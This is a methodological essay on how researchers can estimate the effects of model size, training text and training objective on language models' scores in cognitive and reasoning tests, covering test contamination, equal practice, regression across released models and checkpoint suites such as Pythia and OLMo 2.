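Giving models equal practice before a test removes differences in preparation, but it may also teach the ability under study. Suppose one model is trained on a corpus with many worked mathematics problems and another on a corpus with none. The first scores 40% and the second 20%, but after both train on 600,000 practice problems, each scores 60% (invented numbers). The first corpus may have taught only the test's format, or it may have taught mathematics, which the second model then learned during practice. Either way, the final scores would be the same, and a researcher who reported only those scores would conclude that the corpus made no difference.

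The causal analysis by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assumes that practice after pretraining resembles the practice that developers mix into pretraining. To check this, they trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones by compute and accuracy. On GSM8K, it was right 74% of the time before the older models were given extra practice and 53% afterwards, where guessing would give 50%. The analysis also assumes that every model has had so much practice that more would not help. The researchers treat the fact that the gap between older and newer models closed as some evidence for this, but the gap would also close if the practice had taught the older models mathematics.

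The objection is fairly weak for MMLU, because the newer models' lead almost disappeared in cloze form without any extra training. GSM8K has no comparable check, so some of the 19 points may be a real gain in mathematics from better data. The correction also works less well when the practice doesn't match the test. On MMLU-Pro, which lists ten options per question, practice cut the lead only from 3.6 points to 2.4. When six wrong options were removed from each question to match the four-option practice set, it cut the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6.

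A study of data composition should therefore report scores before and after giving every model the same practice. Some of that practice should use the test's format without exercising the ability being tested, such as multiple-choice geography questions before a multiple-choice test of logic. If this closes the gap between the models, the original difference was probably in familiarity with the format. If only practice at logic closes it, the higher-scoring model's original corpus probably did teach some logic.

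### How classic items wore out

Psychological tests are especially likely to appear in training data, because researchers have reprinted the best-known items for decades. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid this by writing 200 new items, 150 of them modeled on the three puzzles of the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the correct answer is 59.

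The smallest OpenAI models mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor tempting. As models grew, the share of tempting wrong answers rose from under 5% in the early models to 80% in the last GPT-3 model tested, compared with 55% in people. That share then fell to 15% in the first ChatGPT model and to zero in the version based on GPT-4, which answered 96% correctly. When told to answer without explaining, the GPT-4 version was still right 88% of the time.

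A bigger network probably didn't cause the first drop, since OpenAI had made that ChatGPT model by training the last GPT-3 model further. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest two other possible causes: more elaborate training on human feedback, and exposure to similar puzzles. They also showed that a few solved examples in the prompt can be enough exposure. The GPT-3 model went from 2% to 92% correct on the puzzle about machines and widgets after two examples, while the bat puzzle needed seven. The items were newly worded, but each type of puzzle has a fixed recipe, such as "subtract one day", which a model can learn from any other puzzle of that type.

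Exposure explains another of their results less easily. The remaining 50 items were questions with a false premise, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. No single method solves all of these questions, yet the share of correct responses rose from 18% in the GPT-3 model to 74% and 88% in the two ChatGPT models, so some of the improvement was probably in general ability.

GPT-3.5 also failed some false-belief stories once they were altered. Michal Kosinski had reported that it could solve such stories about as well as a nine-year-old. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed details that should change the answer. In one original story, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she believes it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could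 see the popcorn, the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. In another story, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is out. When asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 99%, although Mark had put the cat in the box.

Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average. A machine that correctly answers 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but fails completely at 213 × 261 has probably memorised a table, however many easy problems it gets right. This is a good argument against the claim that a model has a general ability, but only if the failures are robust. Ullman had to correct one of the failures he reported, because the model's answer had flipped only when the prompt contained an accidental double space.

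### Recent models on altered items

Newer models handle most of these changes correctly. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, since his own might have entered the training data. They tested GPT-5, Claude, Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek R1, all of which reason at length before answering. Claude scored 10 out of 10 on questions about labels, testimony and similar changes, and 7 out of 10 with its reasoning switched off. But nearly all the models did poorly on two changes. One made the containers transparent, and the other placed the object *on* a container instead of *in* it, so that the returning character could see it. GPT-5 got half marks on the transparent containers, and every other score on these two changes was zero.

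In one of these failures, Claude's reasoning called the story "a classic false belief task", so it seems to have followed a familiar pattern instead of the text. De Haan and colleagues prefer another explanation, that the change is only obvious to someone who can picture the scene. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent bag story in small steps and found that models often fail because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise its contents. If so, the altered story is harder for a reason unrelated to memory or beliefs.

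Riddles give more direct evidence of memory. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 30 riddles from the internet with an altered version that has the trick removed. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered versions, while people solved 50.5% and 80.5%. The gap between originals and altered versions was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the models used extended reasoning, which might have narrowed the gap, since it helped Claude with the false-belief stories.

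Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and to fail the twin. This complicates the use of twins in a training study, because a larger corpus could strengthen a model's memory of the originals and so lower its score on the twins, even if its reasoning is unchanged.

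### A coding benchmark with leaked answers

Contamination can also interact with faults in the test, as it did in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task gives a model a real bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and hidden tests check the model's fix. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

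Engineers at OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name. A programmer with no inside knowledge would usually fail such a task, but a model trained on the published fix could pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and while reasoning about one of them, it recalled release notes that described the unstated requirement.

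To check for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns per task. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's ID number. This proves that the models had been exposed to some of the tasks, but not how many points that exposure added to their scores.

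OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, where the same procedure found less contamination and no case of a model reproducing a complete repair word for word. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too, so a test can be much less contaminated and still be a poor measure.

### What each remedy leaves open

Writing new items ensures that models haven't seen exact copies, provided that they finished training before the items were published. The models may still have seen near copies or practised the format. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) requires a new Cognitive Reflection item to have a tempting wrong answer and a single correct one, and to differ in substance from published items. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because an item so different that it can't be solved by any known method may no longer test the same ability.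 New items may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so researchers should try them on people first. When Hagendorff and colleagues did this, 38% of people's answers to the new puzzles were correct, close to the 41% in an earlier study with the original ones.

A program can generate thousands of items by putting new names and numbers into a template. Researchers can then easily produce a fresh set for every experiment, but all the items share one structure, so a model that has learned the method will solve them all. Publishing the program increases this risk, because developers can use it to produce training data. Ullman declined to supply a generator for this reason, and apologised in a footnote for probably spoiling his own examples.

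Altered twins are the best of these remedies at exposing answers recalled from memory, because the remembered answer is wrong for the twin. But a model may also fail a twin because the change added a new difficulty, as it did with the transparent bag. Researchers can check this with new items that need the same extra inference but don't resemble any famous story. Passing a twin is also weak evidence of ability if the twin has been online for years.

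Searching the training text for test items is the only remedy that measures exposure directly. It requires an open corpus, which rules out most commercial models. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough search, which compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items for exact shared passages, near duplicates and similar meaning. That is about 5 million pairs, which is manageable. A pretraining corpus can have billions of documents, so researchers have to pick out candidates with a faster search and compare only those by meaning. Any paraphrase that the faster search misses goes undetected. A search for test items also can't detect practice with the test's format.

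Researchers who train their own models can search the corpus for test items before training and delete any matches. If some matches remain, they can compare how much a change in training improves scores on items with matches and on items without. Similar gains on both make memorised answers an unlikely explanation, but the models still need equal practice with the test format to control for familiarity with it. The comparison should use gains rather than scores, because items that people copy often may also be easier.

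## Comparing models that others have released

The cheapest way to study training factors is to compare models that other people have released. A researcher gives all the models the same test and uses regression to relate their scores to what the developers have published about size, data and methods. Trott and colleagues, for example, ran all 41 open models in their study on a single machine. However, the researcher can't change which sizes, corpora and objectives the developers combined.

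### A regression with a term for the family

Models from one developer usually share most of their data and methods, so a good regression has a term for the model family. For model i in family j, a simple version is

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁ log Nᵢⱼ + β₂ log Dᵢⱼ + β₃Cᵢⱼ + β₄Hᵢⱼ + uⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where y is the test score, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. C is 1 if the model had extra training on code and 0 if not, and H does the same for training on human feedback. Each of β₁ to β₄ estimates how the score changes with one feature when the others stay the same. The term uⱼ is the amount by which the whole family scores above or below what its recorded features predict, and ε is noise. Statisticians call this a multilevel model, because it has one level for families and another for the models in them.

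The scores in this example are invented:

| | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older family | 50% | 55% | none released |
| Newer family | none released | 65% | 70% |

Within each family, a model with ten times the parameters scores 5 points more. A single line fitted to all four scores rises 10 points per tenfold increase in parameters, because the newer family is both larger and better for other reasons. Giving each family its own fixed intercept returns the estimate to 5. Multilevel models usually treat the family effect uⱼ as a random draw from a normal distribution instead, and the estimate falls between 5 and 10 because it still uses part of the difference between the families.

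A fixed intercept for each model family absorbs everything its members share. If they all have the same pretraining objective and corpus, the regression can't estimate the effect of either. Within a family, developers vary size but hardly ever the pretraining objective, so the method works best for estimating the effect of size and worst for estimating the effect of the objective.

### Seven experiments and 35 models

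*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) turned seven psychology experiments into text and took ten measures of behaviour from them, in addition to performance scores. It then used a multilevel regression on data from 35 models.

In one experiment, the model chooses between spaceships to planets X and Y and looks for treasure where it lands. A ship reaches its intended planet 70% of the time. If the ship for Y lands on X by accident and there is treasure there, a learner that repeats rewarded choices will take the ship for Y again, but one that uses its knowledge of the ships will take the ship for X. Psychologists call the second strategy model-based because it relies on a model of the task. Other experiments measure risk taking (how far to inflate a balloon that may burst), metacognition (how well stated confidence matches accuracy) and patience about money.

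The preprint gives these coefficients:

| Outcome | Feature | Coefficient | z value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average performance | Number of parameters | 0.277 ± 0.39 | 14.1 |
| Model-based choice | Number of parameters | 0.481 ± 0.22 | 4.2 |
| Metacognition | Human-feedback training | 0.461 ± 0.15 | 5.9 |
| Risk taking | Open weights | −0.612 ± 0.11 | −11.4 |

The first interval is almost certainly a misprint. It includes zero, which is impossible with a z value of 14.1. A z value is the coefficient divided by its standard error, so the standard error is 0.277/14.1, or 0.020, and the 95% interval should be about 0.277 ± 0.039. The other three intervals fit their z values.

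Neither the amount of training data nor extra training on code had a substantial effect on performance or on model-based choice. Models trained on human feedback behaved more like people than the other models did, but they were only 11.7% closer to people on the ten original measures. A two-dimensional map of those measures shows them about twice as close, but such maps distort distances. The conference version of the study includes 40 models and reaches the same main conclusions.

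### Estimated sizes and a lopsided sample

An appendix to the preprint lists the features used in the regression, including parameter counts of 1,760 billion for GPT-4, 100 billion for Claude 1 and 200 billion for Claude 2. OpenAI and Anthropic never published these numbers. Coda-Forno and colleagues say they relied on the best knowledge available to them and that errors could make the analysis less precise.

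The guessed sizes may also be biased, since people may assume that a model is large because it performs well. That would exaggerate the effect of size, whereas random errors would usually pull its coefficient towards zero. The appendix also lists all six closed models as larger than any of the 29 open ones, which have at most 70 billion parameters. Above that size, all the regression's data comes from commercial products, which also differ from the open models in their training data and later training. The two Claude models don't help separate size from data, because the larger one is listed with twice as many parameters and also twice as many training tokens (7.4 trillion compared with 3.7 trillion).

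Of the 35 open models, 24 are versions of Meta's Llama 2 or descend from it, and the appendix lists all 24 with 2 to 2.5 trillion training tokens. A regression can't find much effect of data size when data size hardly varies. Only three models count as code models. All three are versions of Code Llama, trained on 2.5 trillion tokens compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2, so they differ from Llama 2 in both the amount and the kind of text. This comparison is very weak evidence that code doesn't matter, and experiments that control the share of code in the training data are a much better test.

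Related models also add less information than unrelated ones. If the scores of m related models correlate at ρ, those models provide as much information about their family's average as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) unrelated models would. With 24 models and a hypothetical correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9 models. Coda-Forno and colleagues allowed for this by grouping fine-tuned models with the model they came from. But a fine-tuned model normally has as many parameters as its original, so the evidence about size comes from comparing the groups, of which there are only about a dozen.

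The study's most convincing comparison, which doesn't rely on regression, is between Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and its chat version. The two performed equally well on the balloon task, but their risk taking was at opposite extremes. Both models have the same size and pretraining, so the difference comes from the chat version's later training, although the comparison can't show which part of that training caused it.

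### When size and data rise together

Trott and colleagues used only open models, from five families, so they did not have to rely on guessed sizes. On the false-belief passages, 14 of the 41 models (34%) were reliably sensitive to what the character had seen. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above chance.

They then related accuracy to the logarithms of the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, and to whether the model had instruction tuning. Together these explained 44% of the variation in accuracy, but only the number of parameters was statistically significant. Each tenfold increase in parameters went with a gain in accuracy of about 8 percentage points, with a standard error of 2. The number of parameters was also the only significant predictor of how well a model's answers matched people's.

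It would be a mistake to conclude that the amount of text makes no difference. When two features rise and fall together, a regression has trouble dividing the credit between them, a problem known as collinearity. If their correlation is r, the standard error of each coefficient is larger than it would be with uncorrelated features by a factor of

1/√(1 − r²)

| Correlation between log size and log tokens | Standard error multiplied by |
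|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 3.2 |

Suppose a tenfold increase in tokens adds 8 points, and the standard error of that estimate would be 3 if model size and tokens were uncorrelated. The effect would then be 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is clearly significant. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard error grows to 6.9, and the same effect is only 1.2 standard errors from zero. Restoring the original precision would take 5.3 times as many models, or about 216 instead of 41.

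Among the five families, the number of training tokens mostly identifies which family a model belongs to. All the Pythia models trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while newer families used trillions. The coefficient for tokens therefore mixes the effect of the amount of text with the effects of everything else that has changed since Pythia. Saved checkpoints from a single training run are a better way to study the amount of text.

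The evidence on size is stronger, because several of the families include a range of sizes. But the regression has no family term, so the standard error of 2 points is calculated as if the 41 models were independent, even though many are pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Size also leaves a lot unexplained. The best accuracy, 74.5%, came from OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, which beat the version with 32 billion.

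Larger models also do better on other tests, though not on every task. McDuff (2024), in *Cognitive Assessment of Language Models*, found that the number of parameters predicted scores on tests of executive function, reasoning and memory. Every model did poorly on visual-spatial reasoning, which may be a floor effect.

### Adding the composition of the data

Parameter and token counts are the easiest features to collect, but they don't describe the content of the training text. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) recorded far more about 92 base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, including the network's design and the shares of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic text in the corpus.

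Many developers don't publish those shares, so Liu and colleagues also estimated them from the models' output. They gave each model only a start-of-text marker, let it write 5,000 to 10,000 passages, and sorted these by type with a classifier. In a check against known corpora, the estimated share of web text had a correlation of 0.92 with the actual share.

They then used decision trees to predict each model's scores on 12 benchmarks, first from size and tokens alone and then with the other features added. They measured the average error on models held out of the fitting. These are three of the results, in percentage points:

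| Benchmark | Guessing the median score | Size and tokens | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 |

The added features reduced the prediction error by a relative 3% (on MathQA, another mathematics test) to 28% (on Lambada, where the reduction was 2.7 percentage points). On GSM8K, model size and number of training tokens reduced the error by 9.6 points, and all the other features together reduced it by another 0.9. Data and design clearly help to predict scores, but on many tests they help much less than scale.

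Even these gains may be slightly overestimated, because Liu and colleagues chose the extra features by how much each reduced the error on these same 92 models. Their p-values, some as small as 10⁻²², come from repeating the analysis with 50 random seeds. This shows that the gain doesn't depend on a lucky split of the models, but not that it would be as large in a new set of models. If models from one family are on both sides of a split, a feature such as the type of positional encoding (how the network represents word order) can also improve predictions just by identifying the family.

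The most useful finding is that models with more code in their training data did better at programming, but those with more than about 20 to 25% code did worse on several tests of language and everyday reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest 15 to 25% as a compromise. To check this, they trained models with 460 million parameters on corpora with different shares of code, and the results largely agreed. About 8% was best for natural-language tasks alone. Their prediction that more web text would make answers less truthful held up less well. By one measure, a model trained on 50% web text did slightly better than one trained on 30%.

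Liu and colleagues included only decoder-only models, which normally train by predicting the next token. This makes the models easier to compare, but their pretraining objective barely varies, so the analysis can't estimate its effect.

### Claims about the objective

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) concluded in *CogLM* that the two key factors in models' cognitive abilities are parameter size and "optimization objective". They wrote 1,220 multiple-choice questions to test ten abilities from Jean Piaget's theory of child development. The evidence is much better for parameter size than for the objective.

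Larger models scored higher in both of the model families compared. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, scores for Meta's OPT models rose from 7.1 with 125 million parameters to 15.5 with 6.7 billion, and scores for Llama 2 chat models rose from 31.0 with 7 billion parameters to 54.6 with 70 billion. The Llama 2 comparison isolates the effect of size fairly well, because the three sizes were trained on the same amount of text.

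The claim about the objective rests on a single pair, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and its chat version. Meta fine-tuned the chat version on dialogue and then trained it on human feedback, so the data changed as well as the objective. Wang and colleagues also scored the two models differently. They combined each answer option with the question and took the one the base model rated most probable, but had the chat model write its answer with an explanation. The scoring method can greatly affect results. In their appendix, OPT with 125 million parameters scored 38.7 on one ability when they compared the probabilities of full answers, and 0 when they compared the probabilities of the option letters.

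The text and the full table of scores are also inconsistent. According to the text, the chat version did far better than the base model at every stage of development, but in the table the two models have identical scores on all ten abilities, averaging 54.6. One of the rows is presumably a copying error, and readers can't tell from the table what the missing scores were.

In the smaller pairs in the same table, the chat version had the higher average both at 7 billion parameters (31.0 compared with 20.5) and at 13 billion (37.8 compared with 23.4), but it did worse on planning and on the logical relations between statements. At 7 billion parameters, the base model scored 24.4 on planning and the chat version scored −0.1, about the same as guessing. These pairs support a more limited claim, that chat training, or the way of scoring chat models, seems to have raised some scores and lowered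 others.

A sample with more varied objectives wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?*, Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues (2021) tested 240 models, some trained to fill in hidden words and others to detect words that another network had replaced. They wanted to know whether the same questions are difficult for models and people, so they didn't estimate the effect of the objective. That would have been hard, because the 183 transformers in the sample came from only ten designs, many of them fine-tuned repeatedly on different data, and a change of objective usually came with a change of architecture or corpus. For a factor that varies only between designs, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 240.

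### A leaderboard with 1,186 models

*Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024) analyzed 1,186 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of scores on six benchmarks. It found no conclusive evidence that scale, training type or architecture significantly improves performance, which is nearly the opposite of what the other studies concluded.

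Their results don't support such a broad statement. They fitted a curve relating the score on each of six benchmarks to the number of parameters, with a random effect for architecture, and the effect of parameters was highly significant (p < 0.001) for all six. The curves were not always smooth, and larger models didn't steadily improve on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. This is a good reason to doubt that every score rises with size, but not that size is related to performance.

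The result for training type is harder to interpret. When Sun and colleagues compared groups directly, base models differed significantly from instruction-tuned ones on all six benchmarks. But adding training type to a regression that already included architecture made no significant difference. One possible reason is that the type of later training matters less than the model it starts from. Another is that the sample is too uneven. Only 1.8% of the models, or about 21, had reinforcement learning from human feedback, while 54% used the Llama architecture. With only 21 varied models to compare with hundreds of others, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the groups are equal.

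The analysis also leaves out the number of training tokens, so the curve for parameter count may include some of the effect of data. A random effect for architecture controls for this only partly, because two developers can train the same architecture on different text. Adding more models from the same leaderboard would make the estimates more precise but would not remove this confound.

### Which models reach the sample

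Released models are not a random sample of what developers train. A developer is more likely to publish a model that did well, and this can hide a real effect. Suppose that an ordinary small model scores 50%, that a larger size adds 10 points and that better data adds another 10. If developers release only models that score at least 60%, these are the possibilities:

| Model | Score | Released? |
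|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary data | 50% | No |
| Small, better data | 60% | Yes |
| Large, ordinary data | 60% | Yes |
| Large, better data | 70% | Yes |

Among the released models, the large ones average 65% and the small one scores 60%. Size seems to add 5 points, but its real effect is 10, because small models get into the sample only if they have better data. A researcher who knows the quality of each corpus can correct for this by comparing only the two models trained on better data, but developers rarely publish enough about their data for others to judge its quality.

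Liu and colleagues looked for a related bias, in which small and noisy comparisons exaggerate the benefit of a design choice. After correcting for it, they found only modest benefits of about 0.015 to 0.034, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three popular features of network design. They point out that no correction can recover models that nobody trained or reported.

Release date is another confound. The models in their sample were released between 2019 and 2024, and common choices of architecture and data changed over those years. Newer models have also had more training on test formats, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found. Adding release date to the regression helps control for unrecorded changes, but it may also absorb some of the effect of better data, because data improved over the same period, so it makes sense to report the results with and without it.

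### What a comparison can support

The best argument for comparing released models is that they cover a range that almost no researcher could afford to train. They are especially useful for prediction. Liu and colleagues describe work on observational scaling laws in which Ruan and colleagues (2024) used existing open models to predict a model's performance on one task from its performance on others. Such a prediction can be accurate even if no one knows which training factor produced the scores. It can help a researcher decide which model sizes are worth training, or whether a planned test will be too hard for models of those sizes.

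Comparing released models can also disprove claims that a factor is necessary. On the false-belief passages, the OLMo 2 models with 13 billion parameters matched the GPT-3 version with 175 billion, so a model doesn't need 175 billion parameters to reach that score. This conclusion holds regardless of how developers choose a model's size and training. It doesn't show that size is unimportant, because OLMo 2 was trained on far more text than GPT-3.

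To explain why scores differ, researchers need a causal model, meaning they must specify which variables influence which before fitting. On a leaderboard, the base model affects both which fine-tuning people choose and the final score, so researchers estimating the effect of fine-tuning should compare models with the same base. But controlling for more variables isn't always better. If better data improves reading and reading improves reasoning scores, controlling for reading removes part of the data's effect on reasoning scores.

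Sun and colleagues also predicted each benchmark score from the other five, and suggested that language understanding and knowledge-based reasoning influence models' other capabilities. But the scores may rise together only because developers increase model size and improve training data at the same time, which could also explain the general factor among released models.

Conclusions about size are most trustworthy when the models belong to one family and were trained on the same text, as with Llama 2. Even then, the developer may have changed other settings along with size, such as the learning rate. Conclusions about data composition are better treated as hypotheses, and released models have hardly any usable variation in pretraining objective. Researchers can still start with such a comparison and then train small models to test what it suggests, as Liu and colleagues did when they varied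 the share of code in the training data.

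## Varying model size and the amount of training text

The three sizes of Llama 2 are fairly easy to compare because Meta trained them all on the same amount of text. A few developers have gone further and released suites of models for research, along with the training text and many checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Researchers can use these suites to vary the number of parameters and training tokens while much else stays fixed, without training any models themselves.

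### Pythia and OLMo 2

Pythia is a set of language models from the research group EleutherAI, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained them on about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, in 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. It saved every model after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 steps, and then every 1,000 steps. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) used eight of these models because all eight were trained on identical batches of text in the same order. After 1,000 steps, for example, the models with 70 million and 12 billion parameters had been trained on the same 2.1 billion tokens.

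OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, comes in sizes of 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and its training text is public. The 7B model was trained on 3.9 trillion tokens and the 13B on 5 trillion, so their final checkpoints differ in both size and amount of training text. Comparing checkpoints with equal token counts avoids this problem.

Even in Pythia, the models differ in more than size. The model with 410 million parameters has 24 layers, the one with 1 billion has 16, and the one with 1.4 billion has 24. If a score dips at 1 billion parameters, the smaller number of layers may be the cause.

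Treating checkpoints from a long run as finished short runs also makes the benefit of more text look larger than it is. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it briefly at the start, then lower it gradually until the planned end of the run. Halfway through a long run it is still high, so the parameters are still moving around a lot. In a run planned to end at that point, the learning rate would already be low, the parameters would have settled, and the loss would normally be lower. The checkpoint therefore makes short training look worse than it is. One remedy is to continue training briefly from each checkpoint while lowering the learning rate to near zero.

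### A formula for the loss

Loss depends on size and text in a fairly regular way. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited text. The estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

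For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.34, or about 2.39. With 7 billion parameters and the same text, the middle term falls to 0.18 and the loss to 2.21. These numbers are only illustrations, because the constants depend on the corpus and on how the developer splits text into tokens. For the same reason, researchers can't directly compare the losses of Pythia and OLMo 2.

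A lower loss doesn't guarantee a better score on a particular test, because loss is an average over all tokens and very few of them depend on any one ability. Suppose that predicting one token in 100,000 requires keeping track of what a character believes, and that the probability a model assigns to each of those tokens rises from 0.5 to 0.9. This would be a large improvement, but it would lower the loss by only log(0.9/0.5)/100,000, or about 0.000006. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ greatly on a test of this ability.

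### What to hold fixed

Compute depends on both parameters and tokens, so researchers cannot vary size and hold everything else fixed, although they often say they did. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Bigger is not always better*, where they call "bigger" underspecified. A researcher who has trained a 1B model on 100 billion tokens can match a 7B model to it in at least four ways. The losses come from the formula, which gives 2.39 for the 1B model.

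| What the two models share | Tokens for the 7B model | Compute relative to the 1B model | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 billion | 7 times | 2.21 |
| Compute | 14 billion | the same | 2.46 |
| Tokens per parameter | 700 billion | 49 times | 2.07 |
| Loss | 23 billion | 1.6 times | 2.39 |

The larger model has lower loss when both models are trained on the same number of tokens, but higher loss when both are trained with the same compute, because it is then trained on too little text for its size. Two careful studies could therefore correctly report opposite effects of size if one held tokens fixed and the other held compute fixed.

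Matching tokens shows whether a larger network learns more from the same text, which is usually what a psychologist wants to know. Matching compute shows how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. Matching tokens per parameter is close to what developers do when they scale up, since the results of Hoffmann and colleagues suggest doubling the text whenever the parameters double. This comparison shows what a larger training effort achieves, but can't separate the effect of size from that of text. Matching loss shows whether size still matters among models that predict text equally well.

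"The same text" is ambiguous too, because a model can be trained on a corpus more than once. Wilcox and colleagues organised the BabyLM Challenge, in which teams trained models on at most 100 million words, about as much as an American child has heard by age 12. Teams could repeat the corpus as often as they liked. The winning team made hundreds of passes over it, though in a follow-up experiment most of the benefit came in the first 20. Twenty passes over 100 million words make 2 billion words of training but only 100 million words of distinct text, so a study should report both numbers.

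### Size and tokens in the false-belief task

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used both suites to study how model size and the number of training tokens jointly affect performance. They tested checkpoints of four Pythia models (14 million to 12 billion parameters) and three OLMo 2 models (1, 7 and 13 billion) on the 192 false-belief passages described earlier, such as the one about Sean and the book.

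Pythia models of every size stayed around chance. The smallest OLMo 2 model also did, even though it was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models improved, towards the end of the main stage of pretraining. Rivière and colleagues conclude that a model needs both enough parameters and enough text.

Their regression supports this with a positive interaction between parameters and tokens (β = 0.07, standard error 0.008), both measured in standard deviations. The coefficient appears to be in log-odds. If so, a model near 50% accuracy that is one standard deviation above average on both gains a little under 2 percentage points beyond the separate effects. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the standard error, because all the data comes from seven models and the regression allows them to differ in average accuracy but not in how fast they improve.

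The interaction could also come from the outcome measure, as with the all-or-nothing scores discussed earlier. The formula for loss has no interaction, since going from 1 to 7 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.17 however much text the model was trained on. But if accuracy stays at chance until the loss is low enough, and reaching that point takes both more parameters and more text, a regression on accuracy will still show an interaction.

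The 13B OLMo 2 model is almost the same size as the 12B Pythia model and was trained on about 17 times as many tokens, but their corpora and training recipes also differ, as they do among the models in the 41-model regression. The late improvement within the 7B and 13B runs is better evidence of the effect of more text, because each model kept the same design throughout. However, the learning rate normally falls as the token count rises, so some of the gain may come from the parameters settling rather than from the additional text. A 7B OLMo 2 model trained to completion on 300 billion tokens would help separate these explanations.

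### A bias towards false beliefs

In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 models on the same passages, including OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters. They concluded that increasing model size improves performance on false-belief passages but worsens it on true-belief ones.

The average over all passages gives no hint of this. For OLMo 2 at the end of the main pretraining stage, it rises steadily with size, from 52% to 57%, 64% and 73%. The accuracies for each type of passage also show how often each model chose the object's original location, which is correct only if the character did not see the move:

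| Last sentence and condition | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "goes to get", move not seen | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| "goes to get", move seen | 23% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| "thinks", move not seen | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| "thinks", move seen | 25% | 31% | 81% | 65% |

The 1B model chose the original location about a quarter of the time in every condition, so what the character saw hardly affected its choice. With "goes to get", the gap between the two conditions grew from 2 percentage points in the 1B model to 4, 44 and 58 in the larger ones. With "thinks", the 13B model chose the original location on 81% of passages even when the character had watched the move. Its poor score on these passages comes mostly from a strong bias towards that location. The larger models were generally more sensitive to what the character saw, but also had more of this bias. Each percentage comes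 from only 48 passages, so small differences mean little.

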